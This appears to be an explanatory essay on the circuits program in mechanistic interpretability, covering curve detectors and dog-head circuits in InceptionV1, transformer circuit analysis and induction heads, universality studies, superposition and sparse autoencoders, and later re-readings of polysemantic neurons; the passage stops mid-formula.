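# The reductionist bet of the circuits program in mechanistic interpretability

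## What did the circuits program claim, and on what evidence?

Mechanistic interpretability is research that uses a trained neural network's weights and activity to try to work out the algorithms the network runs. A neural network is a large numerical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "beagle". Engineers write the training procedure but not the function itself. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, which can happen without anyone knowing why those numbers work.

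In 2020 a group at OpenAI proposed to explain neural networks by starting with their smallest meaningful pieces and the connections between them. In 2021 a team at Anthropic extended the idea from image-recognition models to language models. Both efforts bet that people can explain a whole network by explaining its parts and their connections, with an amount of work that they or their tools can manage. The researchers themselves do not call the program a bet.

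### The pieces of a network

A neuron is a unit that outputs one number. It takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple rule. In the image network at the centre of the 2020 work, the rule replaces any negative sum with zero (its name is ReLU). For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the output is

max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the w's are the weights and b is a constant. Training sets them all. A positive weight means that activity in the earlier neuron pushes the later one up, and a negative weight means that it pushes the later one down. A neuron "fires" when its output is above zero.

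Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the pixels as input, and each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. An image network of this kind applies each neuron at many positions across the picture, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position.

A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in one layer, such as 0.8 times one neuron's output plus 0.6 times another's. The simplest direction is a single neuron. But some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so a combination of neurons may correspond to one thing more closely than any single neuron does.

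### Three claims and a precedent from biology

*Zoom In*, a March 2020 essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, made three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear, and the essay identifies features with directions, often with single neurons. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them, and in practice it often has fewer than a dozen features. The essay adds that people can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits. The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and tasks.

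Olah and colleagues called these claims "deliberately speculative" and modeled the format on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Schwann claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, that it is both an entity in its own right and a building block of organisms, and that cells form much as crystals do. Biologists kept the first two claims, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues concluded that a strong claim can be worth stating even if it may turn out to be as wrong as Schwann's third. They also noted that the microscope gave biologists a new object of study as well as a sharper view of the old one, and they hoped that close study of neurons would do the same for the study of networks.

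Many researchers doubted even the claim about features. Sceptical papers argued that image networks respond mostly to texture, or that researchers were mistaken about neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning. The essay's evidence against these doubts was thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, and a few worked examples.

### The hope, and what it commits its holders to

Statements about a small circuit are easier to get right than general statements about a whole network, which is far more complicated. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changing its weights will do, and for a very small circuit the prediction is a matter of mathematical reasoning. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that a statement about a circuit covers very little of what the model does, but they hoped that with enough effort, "statements about model behavior could be broken down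 into statements about circuits".

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared understanding a trained network to reverse-engineering software. A compiler turns source code that people can read into a binary that a machine can run but hardly anyone can read. Reverse engineers sometimes work back from the binary to readable code, and the Anthropic team wanted to do the same with a trained network. Developers and users were still discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, in large models years after training. Readable "source code" for a model might offer a more systematic way to explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in models not yet built. The team wrote that they remained a very long way from fully reverse-engineering a large model.

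The bet contains three commitments, and they can come apart:

- The parts have meanings. For each neuron, or at least for each of some set of directions, there is a property of the input that it tracks.
- People can read the connections. Once they know what two features stand for, the weights between them make sense as a step in an algorithm.
- The explanations add up. Enough accounts of features and circuits together explain what the whole network does, at a bearable cost.

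Even if every part of a network is meaningful and every connection is readable, the explanations of the parts may not combine into an explanation of the whole. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell in a grid lives or dies at every step according to how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The parts and connections are easy to understand, yet in general the only way to learn what a large grid will look like after a million steps is to run it. A neural network might be more orderly, since its training data come from an orderly world, but researchers would have to establish this case by case.

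The early documents treat this gap only briefly. Olah's 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* described reverse-engineering a network in two "not at all easy" steps: understand all the neurons correctly, then understand the weights that connect them. It included no separate step for adding these up into an understanding of the whole network. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) was more guarded. It said that if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, this would open a path to reverse-engineering networks completely, but immediately added that not every neuron is meaningful.

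### Ten neurons that detect curves

Most of the early evidence comes from InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The circuits work, published as a series of short articles in the online journal Distill, described the network's roughly 10,000 distinct neurons as few enough for "a group effort" to attack. The team's best-studied case is a family of ten neurons in an early layer, mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels in a preferred orientation, and its output fades as the curve turns away from that orientation. Together, the ten neurons cover all orientations, apart from some gaps that other neurons help to fill. The network developed these neurons while learning to classify photographs, without being trained specifically to find curves.

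Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, four of them about behaviour. They used feature visualization, which adjusts the pixels of an image step by step to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and the result was always a picture of curves. That establishes a causal link, since everything in such an image is there because it raised the neuron's output. The ordinary photographs that made a neuron fire hardest also contained curves in the expected orientation. When shown artificial drawings, the neurons fired at curves near the right orientation and only weakly at straight lines or sharp corners. When the team gradually rotated a photograph, one neuron in the family stopped firing as the next one started.

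In the follow-up study, *Curve Detectors*, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. The images were reliably curves when the neuron fired strongly, but many were not when it fired weakly, which is far more common. The study therefore weighted each level of output by how often it occurs, and found that curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the total. It attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, and closer inspection did reveal faint curves that the labeller had missed. It also found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move the neurons' output by several standard deviations. So "detects curves" is a fair description of these neurons' main function, but it does not fully specify what they compute.

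The other three arguments come from the weights. The preceding layer, mixed3a, contains cruder curve detectors, and a five-by-five grid of weights connects each of these to each full curve detector. When the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc in the shape of the curve that the later neuron detects, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron's sum therefore rises when the earlier detector fires at points along that arc. At each point, the circuit in effect checks for a "tangent curve", the authors' term for a short piece of curve that runs the same way as the larger curve does there. When the earlier detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the sum. The whole pattern rotates with the preferred orientation from one curve detector to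 the next.

So the algorithm can be read from the weights, and the team saw no sign in them of a second, unrelated trigger. This was their fifth argument. They did note a long tail of smaller weights whose role they did not know, and the grids are slightly idealized because they merge two stages of computation and ignore the ReLU between them. The sixth argument was that the later neurons that draw on curve detectors respond to things like circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and combine the curve detectors as one would expect.

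The seventh argument was a reconstruction. If researchers understand how a part works, they should be able to build one. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues reported on a network whose weights they had set by hand instead of by training. Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but its design can be described briefly. Simple edge filters combine into rough lines, which combine into better lines and early curves, which combine into full curves. At each stage, the positive weights run along the tangent of the shape being built. Each family of neurons repeats one pattern at many rotations, so explaining one member also explains the others, which reduces the amount to explain by a factor of about 50.

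The hand-made neurons responded much as the trained ones did to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust to changes of colour and texture. This similarity is the best evidence in the early work that people can understand a network's connections, because a vague or mistaken account of the algorithm would not have produced working weights. It shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but not that the rest of the trained circuit does nothing. The trained neurons' greater robustness suggests that some of the unexplained weights are useful.

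The work was also slow. The team had expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it, although they maintained that the basics of a neuron family are usually visible at a glance. By mid-2020, by Olah's count, they understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80 percent of those in the early layers. Olah also said that no human being yet fully understood any non-trivial network.

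### Dog heads, left and right

The essay's example of a more abstract circuit, which spans four layers, offers evidence that deeper parts of the network can be as orderly as its curve detectors. InceptionV1 has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog, and it contains two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads that face left and one for heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other at each stage, which sharpens the contrast between them, and then both feed into neurons that fire for a dog's head facing either way. The weights also encode layout, so the neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only if it is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training had found this arrangement, since a cruder detector could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They also noted more direct routes to the final neurons, so the two pathways only partly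 explain what makes those neurons fire.

An intervention supports this reading too. Olah reported that when the team removed the detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. A prediction based on the circuit thus held for the behaviour of the whole model. The bet depends on links of this kind, though this one covers only one narrow behaviour.

### Do the same parts form in every network?

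Olah and colleagues had much less evidence for universality in 2020, and they called it "anecdotal". It came from two families of low-level features: curve detectors, and neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Both appeared in several image networks of different design, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. Some low-level features also formed in models trained on photographs of places instead of objects. For a proper test, Olah and colleagues wrote, researchers would have to characterize several features carefully, find the same ones in many models and then show that the same weights connect them. Correlated activity would not be enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for a dog's body can fire together and still be different features. *Curve Detectors* was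 meant to be the first of three articles, ending with a comparison across models, but Distill's list of the published series does not include that comparison.

"Zoom In" argued that research on circuits could continue if universality failed, but its purpose would change. If the claim held in its strongest sense, researchers might compile a "periodic table" of visual features once and use it for every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Universality therefore determines how much of the work on one network carries over to the next.

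In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues measured how many neurons separately trained language models share. They ran the same text through pairs of models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters, and counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's closest match, by correlation, in the opposite model. The number of shared neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons therefore has only about three to five times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction shrinks as models grow. Vision models showed the same pattern, and untrained networks produced hardly any matches.

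The shared neurons were also easier to understand, and the difference was greater in larger models. One shared neuron scored 0.98 out of 1 at picking out JavaScript from a mixed collection of computer code, while an unshared neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. The method relies on correlation, which the 2020 essay described as too weak a standard, and it cannot detect a feature that two models share but spread over many neurons.

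In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 vision models without examining single neurons. They recorded which of 22,248 photographs each model treated as similar and broke each model's pattern of similarities into 50 dimensions. They then scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. Scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54, which is 64 percent of the agreement between repeated analyses of a single model. Human raters could find no meaning in 78 percent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 percent of the most universal. Neither architecture nor training data nor model size explained which dimensions were universal.

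Both studies support the effort to catalogue common, meaningful features, but such a catalogue would omit a substantial part of what a model represents. Mahner and colleagues found that the dimensions specific to one model, which are hard to interpret and do not transfer, contributed as much to its pattern of similarities as the universal ones did.

The evidence on circuits is thinner than the evidence on features. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small language models up to 50 times each from different random starting points. They compared attention heads across runs. These components move information between positions in the text and appear in most published circuits for language models. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity between a head and its best match in another run fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70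 in the fifth. Deeper models diverged more in their middle layers. A change to the training method made the heads considerably more stable, so part of the divergence comes from how the models are trained.

How much universality appears also depends on the level of description. In 2023 researchers reported that small networks trained on the same task, addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, had formed entirely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined the case and found that the networks' internal activity had equivalent geometry, which reopened the question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of the field, concludes that the evidence supports a weak form of universality, in which features and circuits recur across models, tasks and scales. It adds that if only the weak form holds, even a complete understanding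 of one model may not carry over to others. In 2020 Olah and colleagues had allowed for the possibility that some lessons would transfer and researchers would have to learn the others from scratch for each new model.

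## How did the 2021 framework take small language models apart?

Language models have a different architecture from InceptionV1, so the Anthropic team had to work out again which parts to explain and what connects them. Elhage and colleagues set out their answer in December 2021 and tried it on some of the smallest models that can predict text.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The models in this work had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each position in a text, a model outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probability the model assigns to each token coming next.

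The transformer is the design behind modern language models. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and sometimes tens of thousands in a large one. That vector starts the residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the text has its own sum, which the model converts into logits after the last layer.

A standard transformer alternates between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that position and all earlier ones. It "attends" to the positions with the most weight and adds information from them to the residual stream at the current position. An MLP layer contains the model's neurons and processes each position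 separately.

Layers read from the stream and write to it by multiplying vectors by matrices, which are fixed tables of weights. This connects even distant layers directly. If you multiply the matrix that an earlier layer writes with by the matrix that a later layer reads with, the product describes how the earlier layer affects the later one. Elhage and colleagues called these products virtual weights, and they play the same role as the grids of weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1. The individual numbers in the stream need not mean anything, because the model would behave exactly the same if you rotated the whole stream along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.

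The team studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, typically with 12 attention heads per layer. They left out the MLP layers partly because attention heads posed problems that the work on image models had not faced, and partly because the team had much less success with MLP neurons. They called this a major weakness of the work.

### From a product of layers to a sum of paths

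A network with many layers is hard to interpret because each layer works on the output of earlier layers. The 2021 paper's main technique was to multiply the layers out, just as (1 + a)(1 + b) expands to 1 + a + b + ab. The 1 stands for the residual stream carrying a vector past a layer unchanged, and a and b stand for what the heads in two successive layers add. Each term in the expanded sum is a complete path from an input token to the output logits, and researchers can study each path separately.

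The simplest case is a transformer with no layers at all:

T = W_U W_E

T is the function from tokens to logits. W_E, the embedding matrix, turns a token into a vector, and W_U, the unembedding matrix, turns a vector into logits. Nothing moves information between positions, so the model predicts the next token from the current one alone. The best it can do is learn how often one token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The same direct path exists in every larger transformer, where it tends to represent the pair frequencies that more general rules don't capture.

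With one attention layer, the sum becomes

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The symbol ⊗ combines an operation across positions (on its left) with an operation on the vector at each position (on its right). Id is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so the first term is the model with no layers. The sum Σ_h runs over the heads. A^h is the attention pattern of head h, a table of how much the head attends from each position to each other position. W_OV^h is the product W_O^h W_V^h. W_V^h reads information from the stream at the position the head attends to, and W_O^h writes it into the stream at the current position.

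### Where a head attends, and what it does there

The attention pattern has a formula of its own:

A^h = softmax(tᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E t)

Here t stands for the tokens of the text, and the superscript ᵀ transposes a matrix, turning its rows into columns. W_QK^h is again a product of two matrices, (W_Q^h)ᵀ W_K^h. W_Q^h computes a "query" from the current position, and W_K^h computes a "key" from each position the head could attend to. The better a key matches the query, the higher the score. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.

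Each head therefore has two circuits, and each is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens. The QK circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, determines where the head attends, and each entry is the score for attending from one token to another. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV^h W_E, determines what the head then does to the prediction. Each of its entries is the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. It makes sense to separate the two because, if you record the model's attention patterns in one run and freeze them in a second, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

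Together, the two tables describe three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues called skip-trigrams. In each pattern, an earlier token and the current token, with any amount of text between them, change the probability of a particular next token. A list of skip-trigrams does not quite fully describe a head, because attention weights add up to one. A strong match elsewhere in the text can therefore draw attention away from the earlier token and leave the skip-trigram with almost no effect.

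Most of the heads copy. When such a head attends to a token, it makes that token more likely to come next, and it attends mainly to tokens that could plausibly follow the present one. The team counted these heads using the eigenvalues of the OV circuit. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits when the head attends to it. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mainly copying, and direct inspection of the weights supported this. Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still make some tokens less likely to repeat.

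The tables also revealed a mistake that would be puzzling from the model's outputs alone. Suppose a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes it attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and its OV circuit then raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit's effect doesn't depend on which word the head attended from, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights. They did not measure how much the errors worsened the model's predictions, and other heads may partly correct them.

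Elhage and colleagues said that whether people fully understand a one-layer model depends on what "fully" means. One expanded OV circuit has an entry for each pair of tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary, or about 2.5 billion entries. They compared their understanding to that of someone who looks at a large database and knows what it means to query it. No mystery remains about the algorithm, but the tables contain far too much for anyone to hold in their head. This matters for the reductionist bet because a one-layer model's connections are readable and its paths add up by construction, yet the explanation is still too large for a person to use without some way to summarize it.

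### How an induction head works

With a second layer, an earlier head can change a later head's queries or keys, and so where it attends, or it can supply the information that the later head moves. In the two-layer model the team examined most closely, the important combinations of heads worked through the keys and produced what the team named induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

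A model given the text "Aunt Sally waved, and Aunt" has to predict what comes after the second "Aunt". In this example, each word is one token.

1. In the first layer, a "previous-token head" attends from every position to the one before it and copies across which token was there. The residual stream at "Sally" now also contains the information that the preceding token was "Aunt".
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the second "Aunt" from the present token, but it computes its keys from the information that the previous-token head has moved. The key at "Sally" therefore matches the query, and the head attends to "Sally".
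3. The head's OV circuit copies, so the logit of "Sally" goes up.

If the current token has not appeared before, an induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does almost nothing. Heads in the one-layer models could copy a token only where learned statistics made it plausible, whereas an induction head applies the same rule to any token. Nelson Elhage told Quanta Magazine (2022) that this looked "a little more like abstract reasoning, or implementing an algorithm".

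The rule should hold even for nonsense, where knowledge of English can't help. To test this, the team drew random tokens from the vocabulary, repeated the sequence three times, and found that the induction heads attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. The weights were also consistent with the account. If it is correct, the QK circuit should match identical tokens through the previous-token head, and the OV circuit should copy. Both should then have strongly positive eigenvalues, and in all the induction heads they did.

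The account was still too simple. After publication, the team found a bug in their software that had distorted a diagram of how strongly second-layer heads draw on each first-layer head. In the original diagram, only one first-layer head, the previous-token head, played a significant part. That head was just as important in the corrected diagram, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

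Other researchers measured the gap in a different small model. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested hypotheses by replacing a model's internal activity wherever a hypothesis implied that this should make no difference, then checking how well the model still predicted. A simple account much like the three steps above explained 35 percent of the loss, the standard measure of prediction error. A somewhat more general account, which allowed information to reach the induction heads by more routes, explained 89 percent. The three steps are thus the core of a real mechanism, but they omit details that much of the heads' behavior depends on.

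### What the small models left out

MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues expected their method to explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads in a full model interact with MLP layers. To explain more, they would need neurons they could interpret individually, and they had found few.

The number of paths is another obstacle. Two layers of 12 heads contain 12 × 12 = 144 pairs in which one head can use the other's output. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, lists 96 layers with 96 heads each. That makes about 42 million pairs of heads in different layers, and about 126 billion chains of three.

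Most of these chains may do nothing of interest. In the two-layer model, the team froze the attention patterns and measured how much the predictions improved when information could pass through two heads in a row instead of one. The improvement was small, so for that model they could ignore the information carried by the 144 pairs of heads, although pairs in which one head affects where another attends remained essential. They suspected that longer chains would matter more in larger models. A method for large models therefore needs some way to find the few chains that matter, or to avoid listing chains at all.

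### Induction heads in larger models

In a follow-up study, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used the induction head to test whether findings from tiny models carry over to larger ones. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. By in-context learning they meant that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and they measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. The weights of large models were too difficult to read, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes the model more likely to predict it.

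Olsson and colleagues examined 34 transformers over the course of training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when most of the in-context learning also appeared. When the researchers changed the architecture so that induction heads could form sooner, in-context learning also improved sooner. When they switched off induction heads in small models, in-context learning fell sharply. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without MLP layers, but mainly correlational for large models.

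Some later evidence fitted the proposal. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* examined OPT-66B, a large model with 66 billion parameters, and found a small set of heads that did induction. These overlapped with the heads that mattered most for 14 practical tasks.

The overlap may have a different explanation. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with "function-vector heads", whose output encodes the task that a set of examples demonstrates. They gave 12 models, with up to 7 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a task and then a new question. Because some heads score highly as both types, they switched off induction heads while sparing the leading function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this harmed performance about as little as switching off heads at random. Switching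 off function-vector heads did much more harm. Olsson and colleagues had used "in-context learning" for a different ability, and induction heads mattered more for their measure of it, although that difference shrank as models grew.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) found the same division in three models of around 3 billion parameters, each trained differently. Function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples, and induction heads mattered more for the fall in loss between early and late tokens. So induction heads contribute to the behaviour of larger models, but the broad hypothesis of 2022 looks wrong for learning a task from examples.

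Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training, while the reverse never happens. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports a related decline in the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-7B, where the direct contribution of heads that favour a copied answer fell by more than 85 percent between 9 billion and 336 billion tokens of training.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found the same basic mechanism in a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". One group of heads marks "Sally" as following "Aunt", as in the two-layer model. But the heads that later attend to "Sally" respond to names in general and, separately, to names of aunts and uncles, as well as matching a token. When the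 researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from what these heads could match, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending.

In the same model, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) found that induction heads in early layers mostly copy literally, while those in middle layers match more loosely. One head matches words that rhyme. At "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in the poem, and makes a line break more likely. Its OV circuit copies just as a literal induction head's does, so the looseness is only in where the head attends.

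The most recent result, *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (November 2026), returns to the original aim of working out what heads do from their weights. It computes one number per head, which reflects how strongly the head's attention depends on token position. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the ten strongest induction heads always had low values, within the bottom 7 to 30 percent depending on the model. Many other heads also have low values, so the number narrows the search for induction heads, but identifying them still requires running the model.

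All of this work treats the attention head as a natural part, which may be a mistake. Luger and colleagues described a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does three unrelated jobs: it links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and helps track the width of a line. They also suspected that some operations are spread over several heads, but had no confirmed case in a large model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives a hint that they are. It split a language model's attention weights into simpler components, and none of the components that determine where heads attend lay within a single head.

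## Does each part have a meaning of its own?

Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their 2021 models partly because they had found few neurons they could interpret. "Zoom In" had already reported this problem in InceptionV1, where neuron 4e:55, in a fairly late layer, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the neuron detects something these have in common. Feature visualization had produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and they saw no subtle property that all of these shared.

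Polysemantic neurons like this one make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections, and researchers cannot consider any of them separately. A positive weight might exist because the front of a car is evidence for a truck, while its effect on the cat-leg meaning is an accident that training did not remove. This problem mostly did not arise for the curve detectors because each has one main meaning. For the other neurons, Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a network into pure features or to train networks that never form polysemantic neurons.

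### A car among the dogs

Olah and colleagues based their explanation of why such neurons form on a single circuit. Layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 contains a neuron that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car feature seemed to spread across several neurons that mainly detected dogs, rather than feeding a better car detector. Because the network already had a pure car neuron before it mixed the car feature with others, they judged the mixing to be "in some sense, deliberate". They called it superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

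The idea rests on a fact of geometry. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Let a and b be the directions of two features, each of length one, and let the features be present with strengths α and β. The layer's activity is then αa + βb, and a later neuron that reads along a receives

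a · (αa + βb) = α + β(a · b)

The last term is interference from the other feature. It is zero if the directions are at right angles. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, a · b is typically about 0.03 in size for two directions picked at random, so the interference is slight, and a ReLU can cut small errors to zero. The errors add up when many features are active at once. Cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph, so a network could store them in overlapping directions with little loss of accuracy.

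*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes polysemantic neurons from superposition, which is only one possible explanation for them. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because it tracks a single property for which the observer has no concept. A commenter on the post imagined a neuron that becomes more active when a system warms up and also when two separate gases mix. Both changes increase entropy, but someone who had never heard of entropy would call the neuron polysemantic.

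### From neurons to learned features

In 2022 an Anthropic team tested the hypothesis in "Toy Models of Superposition". They showed that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions if each feature is rarely active. Many researchers then stopped treating the neuron as the unit of study and turned to features extracted by a second network, most often a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activity x of some part of a model and computes

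f = ReLU(W(x − b₁) + b₂)

where training sets W, b₁ and b₂, and f has many more entries than x. Each entry is the strength of one learned feature, which has its own direction. The autoencoder rebuilds x by adding up these directions in proportion to their strengths. Its training favours accurate rebuilding with few active features, in the hope that each feature will have one meaning.

Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder are studying an approximation of the model. In the LessWrong post *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, the researcher Lucius Bushnaq (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders at a single layer usually made a language model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, broadly agreed and supported measuring the loss in prediction quality as lost computation.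 One concept may also split across several learned features or disappear into another.

### Cammarata's rereading

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of "Zoom In" now at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected the original evidence in October 2026. For superposition to work as Olah and colleagues described, some later neuron must pick out the combination of dog neurons that stands for a car. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that nothing reads that combination. This was also the only such circuit the team had shown, and Cammarata knows of none published since.

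The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that the team now thinks the "dog" neurons detect left-right symmetrical things that face the camera, such as a dog's face or the front of a car. The team concluded this after tracing the circuit and cutting parts of it. The car signal passes through these neurons, but it carries information about pose, which later layers use in separate circuits for cars and dogs.

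Cammarata also proposes a single meaning for the cat-and-car neuron. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes this meaning as a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces, and some flames and jets of water, also make the neuron fire, while rounded shapes inhibit it. The flames and jets are the best evidence for this reading, since they share little with cats or cars except their outline. The V shape less obviously explains the neuron's response to cat legs.

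The 2020 team ruled out a shared property because of the images feature visualization produced, and Cammarata now blames the tool. InceptionV1 learned from many pictures of cats and dogs, so searching for the image that activates a neuron most strongly tends to add fur and whiskers, even when the neuron mainly detects something else. The newer version of feature visualization keeps the artificial image closer to the way real photographs activate the network.

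Better tools explain only part of the change. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, its deep layers were still hard to interpret. With the same training data and network size, architectural changes meant to help deep layers learn raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99 to 100 percent. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which larger versions divided among several neurons.

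This suggests that how readable a network is depends partly on its design. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* supports that view with a contrasting case. In AlexNet, an image network older than InceptionV1, single neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most.

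In another experiment, Cammarata cut the layer that holds the curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again. The ten neurons came to detect broader categories of shape, such as curves and closed loops in general. This counts against the simplest version of superposition, which predicts that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated features together. But this may be an unfavourable place to look for superposition. Ten neurons allow few directions that are almost at right angles, and curves and edges appear together in most photographs, so packing them together would cause constant interference.

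Cammarata's alternative is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops offshoots of its first meaning during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. If its meanings are related, they may also have related consequences, and a single weight could make sense for all of them. But people can find a chain of associations between almost any two things after the fact. Snapshots from training, which Cammarata has examined, and successful predictions about new inputs are both stronger evidence than a plausible chain.

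### From 1.7 percent to 90 percent

In 2023 Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of a much smaller language model, GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each neuron based on text that made it fire, and the team tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activity. By their most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable. The same year, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14.

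For Qwen3-32B, a recent language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's output. In models of this kind the output can be negative as well as positive, because it is a product of two numbers:

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

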